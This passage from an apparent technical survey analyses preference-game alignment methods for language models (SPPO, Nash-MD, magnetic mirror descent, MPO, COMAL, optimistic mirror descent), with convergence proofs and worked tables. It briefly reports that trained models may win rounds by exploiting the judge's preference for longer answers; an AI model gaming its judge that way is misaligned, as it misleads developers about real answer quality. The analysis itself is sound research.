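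This is not an accident of the numbers. Let π* be an equilibrium that gives every response positive weight. No response beats π* more than half the time, and the responses' win rates against it, averaged with the weights of π*, come to one half. None can be below one half either, so every response wins exactly half the time against π*, and π* wins exactly half the time against every policy. Taking the logarithm of the update and averaging over π* gives

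KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) − KL(π*, πₜ) = log Zₜ − η · (lead of π* over πₜ)

and the lead is zero. The distance therefore changes by log Zₜ. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Since the leads average zero under πₜ, Zₜ is at least exp(0) = 1, and the distance cannot fall. It stays the same only if every lead is zero, which means that πₜ is already an equilibrium. In the example, log Zₜ is 0.021, which is the whole of the increase.

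With a fixed step size, the increases do not shrink to zero, because away from the equilibrium log Zₜ has a positive minimum on any region where all probabilities stay above some floor. The policy must eventually leave every such region, so at least one response's probability gets arbitrarily close to zero. A smaller step size only slows this down, because the increase per round shrinks with the square of the step size. With the step size chosen for the theorem, the increases total at most log N over the whole run. The final policy is no closer to the equilibrium than the initial one, though not much farther from it.

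The table follows the example for twelve updates.

| Updates | Probabilities of y1, y2, y3 | KL divergence from the equilibrium | Win rate against the previous policy | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.070 | – | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.443, 0.397, 0.160 | 0.091 | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| 4 | 0.145, 0.616, 0.240 | 0.184 | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| 8 | 0.125, 0.118, 0.757 | 0.400 | 51.6% | 47.9% |
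| 12 | 0.790, 0.032, 0.178 | 0.707 | 52.7% | 48.2% |

The most probable response cycles from y1 to y2 to y3 and back to y1, and the policy becomes more lopsided each time. A rival that always plays y2 beats the last policy 60.2% of the time, so that policy's exploitability is 0.102, twice that of the starting policy. The average of all thirteen policies is about (0.31, 0.30, 0.39), with an exploitability of 0.016. Averaging mostly cancels the excesses in different directions, which is all the regret argument requires.

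If the equilibrium π* gives some responses zero probability, its lead over the current policy can be positive for a while, because π* beats policies that still produce bad responses. During that time, training moves the policy closer to π*. Once the bad responses have almost disappeared, the lead fades and only the push away from π* remains.

Swamy and colleagues saw this kind of circling when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on a plane. They divided the plane into slices around a centre and defined a preference under which a run loses to one that ends one slice ahead of it, so every direction has another that beats it. If two runs end in the same slice, the one that ends farther from the centre wins. By symmetry, the equilibrium should spread the robot's end points evenly over all directions. The trained robot did this only on average, sweeping out full circles as training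 went on.

### Beating the previous round

Every policy in the table beats the one before it, and this holds in general. Rosset and colleagues compare two values of the objective. Staying at πₜ scores exactly one half, since a policy ties with itself and pays no penalty. The update maximises the objective, so it scores at least as much, and therefore

P(πₜ₊₁ beats πₜ) ≥ 1/2 + KL(πₜ₊₁, πₜ)/η

In the first step of the example, the new policy is guaranteed to beat the old one 50.4% of the time, and its true win rate is 50.7%. The difference is log Zₜ/η, and log Zₜ is also the amount by which the policy moves away from the equilibrium. The old policy chooses y1 too often, and the new one exploits this by shifting too far towards y2.

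Each policy can therefore beat the one before it while training goes in circles, because "better than the previous policy" is not transitive in a game with cycles. After eight updates, each of which produced a policy that beat the one before it, the policy wins only 47.9% of the time against the one that training started from. Improvements in each round add up to progress only if they move the policy in the same direction, as they do when one response is better than all the others.

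The guarantee holds for the exact update, which SPO and SPPO share, although Rosset and colleagues describe it as exclusive to their design. Their design collects a large batch of responses per round and trains on it for several passes, which gives the trained network a better chance of coming close to that update. An error of 0.01 in total variation can change a win rate by as much as 0.01, enough to cancel the 0.7-point gain in the example. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), which re-implements DNO, makes explicit that the improvement is over the previous policy, under the judge and prompts used in training. Benchmark scores may not rise every round, and the model may not overtake a fixed stronger one.

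Wu and colleagues compared the rounds using PairRM, the small model that had also judged the training comparisons, and found that newer rounds beat older ones. This agrees with the theory, but three rounds are too few to reveal circling like that in the example, where the policy is still level with its starting point after six updates and first clearly loses to it after seven. A newer round could also win by exploiting the judge more fully rather than by giving better answers. Wu and colleagues suspect that some of the models they compared had learned to exploit PairRM's preference for longer answers.

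### When one response is best

If there is a Condorcet winner y*, a small enough step size brings the policy closer to the equilibrium in every round. The equilibrium always plays y* in this case, so the KL divergence from it to the policy is log(1/πₜ(y*)). The winner's lead over πₜ is positive as long as the policy plays anything else, so the second term in the formula for the change now reduces the divergence. That reduction is proportional to the step size, while log Zₜ is proportional to its square for small steps. Both shrink in proportion to the probability left on the other responses, so the same small step size works in every round.

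Changing one entry in the cycle shows this. If y1 beats y2 two thirds of the time instead of losing to it two thirds of the time, and the start and step size stay the same, the probability of y1 rises from 50% to 72%, then 88%, then 95% in three updates.

Swamy and colleagues prove a faster convergence rate when one option clearly wins. They assume that one option beats every other by at least some margin, and that no two of the others differ by more than that margin. The average policy's gap then shrinks at roughly 1/T, and the probability of each inferior option falls exponentially, so the final policy converges as well. The assumption fails when an option narrowly beats others that form a strong cycle, like the y4 that beat its rivals with 51% to 53% in an earlier example. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of options, so it is too large to be useful for language models.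 Still, when one answer is clearly best, the exponential decline is a reason to trust the last policy more than the average, which includes every early policy, even the untrained starting model.

### What gets deployed

The average policy is awkward to use with a language model. It is a mixture over whole responses, so implementing it exactly means keeping every past model and drawing one at random for each prompt. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a hundred rounds would take 1.6 terabytes. Serving the models would be harder than storing them, because a server would have to keep them in memory or load them on demand. Answer quality would also vary with the model drawn.

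Averaging the networks' parameters does not give the same policy as the mixture. Averaging their next-token probabilities does, but only if each model is weighted by the probability it gave to the text so far, which requires running all of them at once. Swamy and colleagues point out that in theory any mixture is equivalent to a single policy, but a network of fixed size may be unable to represent it. A developer could train one network to imitate the mixture, but this adds another training stage with its own errors.

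Rosset and colleagues' theoretical algorithm returns the mixture. They call deploying it unrealistic, and their practical algorithm returns the model from the round that does best on validation data. SPO's theoretical and practical versions differ in the same way. Wu and colleagues report a separate model for each of SPPO's three rounds and form no mixture. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the guarantees do not apply to a single selected checkpoint trained on finite samples with approximate ratings.

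In a game with cycles, using validation to choose a model does not fix this. Suppose a developer kept all thirteen policies from the example and picked the one with the highest win rate against the starting model. That would be the policy after three updates, which plays y2 about 60% of the time and wins 52% of its comparisons with the starting model. Its exploitability is 0.062, higher than the starting model's 0.050. Beating one fixed opponent does not show that a policy holds up against all opponents, as an equilibrium must. If most prompts have a clearly best answer, picking the best or latest model is sensible, and a uniform average would only bring back worse answers. This is the likelier case for ordinary prompts, because the evidence for cycles in people's preferences is weak.

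## Regularisation and the convergence of the final policy

Without regularisation, mirror descent spirals outward in a cycle. The KL penalty that RLHF uses to keep a model near its reference policy μ can prevent this by pulling the policy back towards μ. The penalty changes the game and therefore its equilibrium, but it makes the last policy converge, so there is no need to store or average the earlier ones.

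### The regularised equilibrium

In the regularised game, each player pays for straying from μ and collects the other player's payment:

payoff of π against π' = P(π beats π') − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π', μ)

The two payoffs still add up to one and the players are still interchangeable. A player has no control over the last term, so against a fixed opponent π' it maximises P(π beats π') − τ · KL(π, μ). This is the RLHF objective with a response's win rate against π' in place of its score, and the solution has the same form: multiply μ(y) by exp(P(y beats π')/τ) and renormalise. At equilibrium, each policy is the best reply to the other, and by symmetry both players use the same one:

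π(y) = μ(y) · exp(P(y beats π)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Unlike the RLHF solution, this is an equation to solve and not a formula to evaluate, because π appears on both sides. Game theorists call its solution a quantal response equilibrium, a term that Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, apply to the regularised preference game.

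The original game can have many equilibria. If two responses tie with each other and beat everything else, for instance, any mixture of the two is an equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that the regularised game has exactly one, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose π and ρ both satisfy the equation. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

log(π(y)/ρ(y)) = (P(y beats π) − P(y beats ρ))/τ + constant

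Now average both sides over π, average them again over ρ, and subtract. The left side becomes KL(π, ρ) + KL(ρ, π). On the right the constant cancels, leaving 1/τ times

P(π beats π) − P(π beats ρ) − P(ρ beats π) + P(ρ beats ρ) = 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 = 0

Two KL divergences that add up to zero are both zero, so π and ρ are the same policy.

### How far it lies from the original equilibrium

The regularised equilibrium π gets at least one half against every rival in the regularised game. Rearranging that guarantee gives

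P(π beats π') ≥ 1/2 − τ · KL(π', μ) + τ · KL(π, μ)

A rival's win rate against π can therefore exceed 50% by at most τ times the rival's divergence from the reference policy μ. At τ = 0.01, a rival with a divergence of 10 wins at most 60% of the time. The bound does not limit rivals whose answers μ would hardly ever produce. If μ gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of one half, a rival that always gives that answer has a divergence of 69, and at τ = 0.01 the bound on its win rate is above 100%.

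Taking μ as the rival gives a bound on how far training can move the model from μ. KL(π, μ) is at most (P(π beats μ) − 1/2)/τ, which cannot exceed 1/(2τ). This upper limit is 5 at τ = 0.1 and 50 at τ = 0.01.

Regularisation can move the equilibrium far from the original one even when one answer is plainly best. Suppose one response beats every other 75% of the time, the others all tie, and the reference policy produces the best one 1% of the time. The equilibrium policy of the original game always gives this response. Its win rate is 0.25 higher than that of the others against any opponent, so in the regularised equilibrium its odds are exp(0.25/τ) times its odds under the reference policy. At τ = 0.1 this factor is about 12, and the policy gives the response only 11% of the time. The share rises to 60% at τ = 0.05 and practically 100% at τ = 0.01.

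RLHF with τ = 0.1 would give the same response 99.8% of the time. A 75% win rate corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score lead of log 3, or about 1.1, which is more than four times the lead of 0.25 in win rate. Because win rates are limited to between zero and one and scores are not, the same τ is a much heavier penalty in the preference game. A developer who reuses the RLHF value will get a model that stays closer to the reference policy.

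In the three-response cycle, the reference policy could be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the starting model from the earlier example. As τ shrinks, the regularised equilibrium then approaches the original one, which gives each response a probability of one third.

| τ | Equilibrium probabilities of y1, y2, y3 | Exploitability in the original game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.378, 0.406, 0.217 | 0.027 |
| 0.05 | 0.335, 0.401, 0.264 | 0.012 |
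| 0.01 | 0.327, 0.351, 0.322 | 0.004 |

The reference policy has an exploitability of 0.050. For any fixed τ above zero, the trained policy's exploitability generally stays above zero however long training runs. *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains agents for games with hidden information, notes the same limit for a penalty towards a fixed uniform policy. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, object that the regularised equilibrium therefore fails to reflect true human preferences, and remove the bias by updating the reference policy during training.

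Their objection holds only if the judge is right everywhere. If the judge is more reliable near the reference policy, part of the distance from the original equilibrium protects against the judge's errors. We can't tell from the algebra how much of that distance is useful, because the derivation assumes the judge's probabilities are correct.

### Nash-MD

The final policy of Nash-MD, a mirror descent algorithm by Munos and colleagues, converges to the regularised equilibrium. Each round uses step size ηₜ and has three parts.

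1. Mix the current policy πₜ with the reference policy by multiplying powers of their probabilities: πₜ^μ(y) is πₜ(y)^(1 − ηₜτ) · μ(y)^(ηₜτ), renormalised. This is a geometric mixture, which amounts to a weighted average of log-probabilities.
2. Compute every response's win rate against the mixture, P(y beats πₜ^μ).
3. Take a mirror descent step from the mixture: πₜ₊₁(y) is πₜ^μ(y) · exp(ηₜ · P(y beats πₜ^μ)), renormalised.

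The mixture serves both as the opponent and as the point from which the step starts. If π* is the regularised equilibrium, Munos and colleagues prove that

KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηₜτ) · KL(π*, πₜ) + 2ηₜ²

Each round removes a fraction ηₜτ of the remaining distance and adds an error of 2ηₜ². With the shrinking step size ηₜ = 2/(τ(t + 2)), this leads to

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1))

The proof combines two inequalities. Because the mixture averages log-probabilities, its distance from π* satisfies

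KL(π*, πₜ^μ) ≤ (1 − ηₜτ) · KL(π*, πₜ) + ηₜτ · (KL(π*, μ) − KL(πₜ^μ, μ))

The mirror descent step then gives

KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(π*, πₜ^μ) + ηₜ · (1/2 − P(π* beats πₜ^μ)) + 2ηₜ²

When the two are added, the KL penalties and the win rate combine into ηₜ(½ − P), where P is the payoff of π* against πₜ^μ in the regularised game. Because π* is the equilibrium, P is at least ½, so this term is at most zero and can be dropped, leaving only the recursion. The penalty on πₜ^μ is part of P only because πₜ^μ is the opponent, which is why Nash-MD plays against the mixture rather than the current policy.

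Guaranteeing a KL divergence of 0.1 between the equilibrium and the final policy takes about 8,000 steps at τ = 0.1 and 800,000 at τ = 0.01. Training starts from the reference policy, where the divergence is at most 5 in the first case and 50 in the second. The constant in the bound can be improved. Each mirror descent step adds an error of exactly log Z, where Z is the step's normalising total, and the Hoeffding bound used earlier for the average policy limits this to ηₜ²/8 instead of 2ηₜ². The same induction then gives a bound of 1/(2τ²(T + 1)), so 500 and 50,000 steps are enough. The bound still depends on 1/τ², so a penalty ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many steps.

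The bound does not depend on the number of possible responses or on how rare they are. The first step size is 1/τ, so the first mixture equals μ and drops the initial policy. This first step gives the RLHF solution with each response's win rate against the reference policy as its score.

These steps update a whole probability table exactly, so the neural-network version that Munos and colleagues ran on text summarisation only approximates them. When Zhou and colleagues compare the methods, they do not say how noisy win rates would affect the theorem for Nash-MD.

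With a constant step size η, Nash-MD does not reach the equilibrium, and the recursion only guarantees that it gets within a distance of 2η/τ. At the fixed point, the mixture is the equilibrium of a slightly different game, with penalty τ/(1 − ητ) instead of the smaller τ that the developer chose, and the policy is the best reply to that mixture.

### Playing against the current policy

Ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game differs from Nash-MD only in its opponent, which is the current policy πₜ. It starts from the same mixture and multiplies it by exp(ηₜ · P(y beats πₜ)). If this update converges, its limit is exactly the regularised equilibrium, even with a constant step size. The earlier regret argument covers only the average policy. Munos and colleagues cite a later proof, for an algorithm called MTPO, that the last policy of this update also converges. The speed of convergence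 depends on the smallest probability the reference policy gives any response, which is extremely small for a language model.

Magnetic mirror descent comes from work on games such as poker and gives a better guarantee. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, attach a second penalty to the mirror descent objective, so that πₜ₊₁ maximises

P(π beats πₜ) − τ · KL(π, μ) − KL(π, πₜ)/η

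The last term keeps each step short. The middle term pulls every step towards a fixed policy, which they call the magnet. The solution is a weighted average in log-probabilities, just as in Nash-MD:

log πₜ₊₁(y) = (log πₜ(y) + ητ · log μ(y) + η · P(y beats πₜ)) / (1 + ητ) + constant

If we set η' = η/(1 + ητ), this is ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game with step size η'. The two methods are therefore the same up to a relabelling of the step size, as Sokota and colleagues also prove.

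Their theorem states that the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ in every round if η is at most τ/L². In a game with finitely many options, L is the largest payoff in absolute value. If one half is subtracted from every win rate in the preference game, L is at most 1/2, so a step size of 4τ always satisfies the condition. This linear convergence is faster than Nash-MD's 1/T rate.

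The proof shows that the two KL penalties outweigh the error from an out-of-date opponent whenever ηL² ≤ τ. The opponent πₜ is one round old, which can push the new policy in the wrong direction by an amount proportional to ηL times the length of the step. The penalties grow with the square of the distances involved. Without the magnet, the error is not offset in this way, and Sokota and colleagues point out that the corresponding gradient method cycles or diverges at any step size.

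Training starts from the reference policy, whose divergence from the regularised equilibrium is at most 1/(2τ). The theorem guarantees that this divergence falls to 0.1 after about 100 rounds at τ = 0.1 and about 15,500 at τ = 0.01. Nash-MD's published bound requires 80 times as many rounds in the first case and 50 times as many in the second. A weaker penalty slows convergence because both the largest safe step and the progress per unit of step are proportional to τ. Wang and colleagues, who adapted magnetic mirror descent to language models, point out that a stronger penalty makes training converge faster, but to a point farther from the original equilibrium.

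### The spiral turned inward

The three-response cycle shows the effect of the magnet. The run below starts from the same policy as before, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and uses the same step size of 6. The starting policy is also the reference, with τ = 0.05.

| Updates | Probabilities of y1, y2, y3 | KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium | Exploitability in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
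| 1 | 0.457, 0.373, 0.169 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.297, 0.496, 0.207 | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 0.298, 0.387, 0.316 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| 12 | 0.368, 0.375, 0.257 | 0.003 | 0.019 |
| Limit | 0.335, 0.401, 0.264 | 0 | 0.012 |

The policy still cycles, first overshooting towards y2, then shifting weight to y3 and back to y1, but each swing is smaller than the last. After twelve updates its exploitability is 0.019, compared with 0.102 in the run without a penalty. Exploitability in the original game rises again between the eighth and twelfth updates because training no longer converges towards the original equilibrium.

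A step size of 6 is more than three times what the theorem allows here. The largest payoff in this cycle is 1/6, so the condition is η ≤ 36τ, or 1.8. The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, though violating it can make the policy diverge. With τ = 0.01 and the same step size, a policy close to the equilibrium moves about 9% farther away with every update, so it spirals outward again despite the penalty. Cutting the step size to 2 restores convergence, but the policy then gets closer by less than 0.2% per update. The final policy therefore converges only if the KL penalty is strong enough for the step size.

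### Why cyclic preferences slow convergence

Splitting the preference function into two parts shows where the turning comes from. The first part is a difference of two scores, f(y) − f(y'). If it were the only part, the best reply would not depend on the opponent's choice, as with the log-odds payoff earlier, and training would have a fixed target.

Any remaining part of the preference function makes the best reply depend on the opponent. In the cycle, this part is everything, and the target runs away as fast as the policy follows. Close to the equilibrium, each update turns the policy sideways, and a straight step sideways from a circle always ends outside it. For small steps in this cycle, the distance from the equilibrium changes by a factor of about

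1 − ητ + η²/216

where ητ is the pull of the penalty and η²/216 is the outward drift. The drift grows with the square of the step size, so a small enough step always lets the penalty win.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, turn this into a convergence rate. They approximate the payoffs as closely as possible by a sum of a function of one response and a function of the other, and define D as the largest error that remains for any pair. For payoffs that change sign when the responses are swapped, this sum is a difference of scores. They prove that magnetic mirror descent, in a version where the opponent is the exact best reply to the current policy, shrinks the KL divergence by a factor of 1 + τ²/D² per round at the best step size, τ/D². The condition has the same form as that of Sokota and colleagues, with D in place of L. The guarantee improves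 because D is never larger than the largest payoff and can be much smaller.

Koriyama and Liang bound D using sums over three responses. Each sum adds the lead of the first response over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first, and it is zero when the leads are differences of scores. They show that D lies between one third of the largest absolute value of these sums and that value itself. In the three-response cycle each lead is 1/6, so the sum is 1/2. D is 1/6, as large as the largest payoff, so the new theorem offers no improvement.

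In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, with scores 0, log 9 and log 2, the best response leads the worst by 0.4, but the payoffs around the three responses sum to only 0.085. With τ = 0.1, the bound based on the largest payoff guarantees that the divergence shrinks by at least 6% per round, while the bound based on D guarantees at least 58%.

D can also be positive when the preferences form a consistent ranking. If y1 always beats y2, y2 always beats y3, and y1 always beats y3, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2, the same as for the cycle. Win rates can't exceed one, so the margins of lopsided preferences don't add up even when the ranking is consistent. The theorem limits how slow convergence can be, and a game with a clear winner will usually converge faster than its D suggests. Using the log-odds of winning as the payoff would make D zero for any Bradley–Terry preferences, but payoffs would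 then grow without limit as the judge approached certainty.

To get the faster rate, a developer also has to know D to choose the step size, and finding it exactly for a language model would mean searching over all pairs of responses. Koriyama and Liang show that when D is smaller than τ, the policy can jump straight to the best reply in every round, without a step penalty, and still converge at a linear rate. They believe, but don't prove, that in general the last policy can't converge this quickly without the step penalty.

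They also analyse the early rounds when D is small compared with τ. The first round, starting from the reference policy, gives approximately the RLHF solution, with each response scored by its average lead over the reference policy's responses. The second corrects for the part of the preferences that scores can't represent, and later rounds change the policy only by amounts that are small compared with D. If real preferences contain only weak cycles, most of what the game adds to reward maximisation should therefore arrive within two exact rounds. The result doesn't cover weak penalties, where D is no longer small relative to τ and the danger of circling is greatest.

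Training a network by gradient steps also shifts the best reply from one step to the next. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a simple self-play gradient method converges if the penalty is strong enough relative to constants of the network, and warn that it may be unstable otherwise. They attribute this condition to the shift in the best reply, which grows as the penalty weakens.

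### Penalties other than reverse KL

The KL penalty used so far is reverse KL. Forward KL instead averages log(μ(y)/π(y)) over the reference policy's responses, so it discourages the model from assigning very low probability to responses the reference policy gives. Nash-MD can't use forward KL because its geometric mixture is derived from reverse KL.

*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the current policy as the opponent and adds a penalty of the developer's choice to the training loss of SPPO, which has none. It extends the theorem of Sokota and colleagues to show that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with that penalty. The theorem requires the penalty to curve at least as strongly as the divergence that limits each step. Forward KL doesn't automatically meet this condition. Its curvature relative to reverse KL is μ(y)/π(y), which is below one for any response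 that the trained policy gives more often than the reference policy does, and training is meant to make preferred responses more frequent.

Adding a penalty helped in tests on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. The results are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for longer answers. After three rounds, the best penalty raised this rate from 28.5% to 35.4% for Mistral-7B, from 38.8% to 43.7% for an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and from 50.5% to 51.8% for Gemma-2B. On the Mistral and LLaMA models, a stronger forward KL penalty shortened the answers, while reverse KL raised the uncorrected win rate. A combination of both did best on Mistral.

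These gains probably don't come from better convergence, since training ran for only three rounds and nobody measured the distance from an equilibrium. Tang and colleagues emphasise a simpler explanation, that the penalty limits over-optimisation of PairRM, the judge in training, which has only 0.4 billion parameters and is easy to over-optimise. They also tuned the type and strength of the penalty for each model, whereas the baseline had no penalty. The experiments are good evidence for keeping a penalty in self-play, but they do not test the theorem.

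## Reaching the equilibrium of the original game

A fixed KL penalty makes the final policy converge, but to the equilibrium of a different game. Two kinds of method try to converge without this bias. Both address the cause of the spiral, which is that the opponent changes at every step. One kind looks for a policy that is a best response to itself, and the other predicts the opponent's next policy.

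### Moving the reference policy

Wang and colleagues take the former approach with Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO). Independently, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, proposed a nearly identical scheme, the Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm. Both repeat two steps:

1. Solve the regularised game with the current reference policy μₙ.
2. Make the solution the new reference policy, μₙ₊₁.

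By the equation for the regularised equilibrium, the new reference satisfies

μₙ₊₁(y) = μₙ(y) · exp(P(y beats μₙ₊₁)/τ) / Z

This is mirror descent with a step size of 1/τ, except that the win rate is against the new policy and not the old one. That one change turns the spiral inward. Let π* be any equilibrium of the original game. Take the logarithm of the equation, average it over π*, average it again over μₙ₊₁, and subtract. The result is

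KL(π*, μₙ₊₁) = KL(π*, μₙ) − KL(μₙ₊₁, μₙ) − (P(π* beats μₙ₊₁) − 1/2)/τ

The last bracket cannot be negative, because an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any policy. Every move therefore brings the reference closer to the equilibrium for any value of τ, so the penalty never has to shrink.

The table shows this for the three-response cycle, with τ = 0.05 and each round solved exactly. The equilibrium of the original game gives each response probability 1/3.

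| Moves of the reference | Probabilities of y1, y2, y3 | KL divergence from the original equilibrium | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.070 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.335, 0.401, 0.264 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.301, 0.367, 0.332 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.319, 0.333, 0.349 | 0.0007 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.334, 0.326, 0.340 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

The first move gives the regularised equilibrium from the previous section, where training with a fixed reference would stop. Each move cuts the divergence to about a fifth of its previous value. Close to the equilibrium of this cycle, each move multiplies the divergence by 1/(1 + 1/(108τ²)), which is 0.52 at τ = 0.1 and 0.01 at τ = 0.01. A weaker penalty therefore requires fewer moves, but each regularised game takes longer to solve.

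When one answer is clearly best, moving the reference has the same effect as weakening the penalty. In the earlier example, one response beats every other 75% of the time and the starting model produces it 1% of the time. At τ = 0.1, the first solution raises that 1% to 11%, and the next three raise it to 60%, 95% and 99.6%. A single solution at τ = 0.05 also gave 60%. Whenever the payoff is a difference of scores, n successive solutions at τ give the same result as one solution at τ/n.

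So the method removes the bias by letting the model move as far from its starting point as the judge's preferences lead it. If the penalty also helps keep the model where the judge is reliable, the method removes that protection too. Moving the reference isn't unusual, though. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced the reference policy every 400 steps when it trained its R1 model by reinforcement learning.

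### What the proofs cover

The abstract of the MPO paper claims that the final policy converges to the original game's equilibrium and also claims a linear rate, but these are separate results. The linear rate comes from a theorem by Sokota and colleagues and holds within each regularised game. The main theorem of Wang and colleagues proves that the sequence of reference policies converges in the limit, but gives no rate.

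An appendix proves that the duality gap shrinks as 1/√N after N moves. But the proof uses the squared Euclidean distance between the policies' probabilities to measure how far apart they are, while the algorithm that Wang and colleagues propose uses KL divergence, so the result doesn't apply to it.

COMAL has no convergence rate either when its reference policy moves, and Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues think that a rate covering all games is unlikely. A rate for a particular game may be possible, but it would depend on a constant that can be arbitrarily large and is hard to estimate for a language model. Algorithms with a Euclidean penalty do have polynomial rates for the final policy, but there is no known efficient way to run them on language models. The COMAL paper does prove a rate for the original game with a fixed reference and a small penalty. With τ proportional to ε, roughly 1/ε²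 updates give a policy within ε of equilibrium.

Nobody can solve a regularised game exactly, so it matters how much error the theorems allow. Wang and colleagues prove convergence when the number of updates between moves grows without limit. COMAL's theorem is more realistic in form, because it allows an error in round t of up to a constant divided by t⁴. But the constant is tiny. For the three-response cycle and the starting policy in the table, the formula requires the first solution to be within a KL divergence of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Each regularised game converges at a linear rate, so reaching this accuracy takes less computation than it might seem, but the theorem doesn't help a developer decide when to move the reference.

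The version of MPO that Wang and colleagues ran on language models has a bigger gap from its theory. To save memory, they use the frozen reference as the opponent as well, and replace both at once after a set number of updates. Between replacements the opponent doesn't move, so training heads for the penalised best reply to it:

μₙ(y) · exp(P(y beats μₙ)/τ), renormalised

This is ordinary mirror descent with a step size of 1/τ, which spirals outward in a cycle. The practical algorithm would therefore lose the property that its theorems establish if it were run to convergence between replacements. The COMAL implementation is closer to its theory because it draws both responses from the current model and holds only the reference fixed.

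#### Which equilibrium

Wang and colleagues describe the equilibrium of the original game as unique in one place and work with a set of equilibria in another. The second is correct, because tied best answers can share the probability in any proportion. If the judge scores two answers the same against every rival, each exact update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays what it was in the starting model. The final policy therefore depends on the starting model. This is harmless here and may even be welcome, since it preserves variety among equally good answers.

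### The full-support assumption

COMAL's convergence theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every string of tokens up to its length limit. As the analysis of mirror descent showed, every response wins exactly half the time against an equilibrium that plays all of them. The assumption therefore holds only if even a page of random characters would win half of its comparisons against the equilibrium policy.

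No sensible judge would produce such a game. The assumption also fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner, because the only equilibrium then puts all its probability on that response. Restricting the model to a short list of decent responses doesn't solve the problem, since every response on the list would still have to tie with the equilibrium.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues call the assumption mild, comparing it with the assumption in earlier papers that training never changes the probability of any response by more than a fixed factor. Their assumption is weaker, but it is still false for language models.

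COMAL probably doesn't need the full-support assumption. The calculation showing that each update moves the policy closer to π* holds for any equilibrium. The proof uses full support to keep every response's probability above a floor, so that no response can approach zero probability during training and still beat the limiting policy. The 75% example has no full-support equilibrium, yet the policy converges to the best answer. MPO's theorem requires only that the starting reference give every response some probability. COMAL's theorem could perhaps be extended in the same way, but it currently does not cover a language model.

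### Predicting the opponent's next policy

The alternative to solving a whole game in every round is to extrapolate. Let wₜ(y) again be the win rate of y against πₜ. If win rates keep changing as they did in the last round, the next ones will be wₜ + (wₜ − wₜ₋₁). Optimistic mirror descent uses this forecast in place of wₜ:

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) · exp(η · (2wₜ(y) − wₜ₋₁(y))) / Z

With KL divergence as the measure of distance, the method is also called optimistic multiplicative weights. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose an equivalent version, Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*. ONPO keeps an auxiliary policy ρₜ. Each round multiplies ρₜ by exp(η · wₜ) to get ρₜ₊₁, then multiplies ρₜ₊₁ by the same factor to get πₜ₊₁. The second multiplication uses wₜ as a forecast for the next round. Each round requires one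 batch of comparisons and fitting the network twice.

#### The average policy

Zhang and colleagues prove that the duality gap of the average policy shrinks as 1/T, compared with 1/√T for ordinary mirror descent. The rate is faster because the forecast is wrong only by as much as the opponent's policy changed since the last round. In self-play the opponent's policy changes exactly as much as the learner's, so the KL term that limits the learner's steps offsets the error.

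Their printed bound is 4√D/T, where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting one. It can't be right for large D. Suppose one response always beats the rest, the rest tie with one another, and the starting policy spreads its probability evenly over 22,000 responses, so that D is about 10. The theorem sets η to 1/2. The best response's win rate exceeds the others' by 1/2 in every round, so its log-odds rise by 1/4 per round and take about 40 rounds to climb from −10 to zero. Until then the gap is close to 1. After 100 rounds the average policy has a gap of about 0.4, but the printed bound is 0.13.

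The standard argument gives about 4D/T in such cases, which matches the example. The result still improves on ordinary mirror descent. Against rivals at a divergence of 10, the earlier bound guaranteed an exploitability of 0.05 after about 2,000 rounds, and this one does so after about 400.

#### The final policy

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the final policy converges at a linear rate if the equilibrium is unique and η is at most 1/8. The KL divergence from the equilibrium then falls like C⁻ᵗ for some constant C above one, which they don't specify. The three-response cycle shows how close to one it can be. Near the equilibrium, each optimistic update multiplies the divergence by

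(1 + √(1 − η²/27)) / 2

for step sizes up to about 5.2. At η = 1/8 this is 0.99986, so halving the divergence takes about 4,800 rounds. When one answer is best but beats its closest rival only 51% of the time, halving takes about 550.

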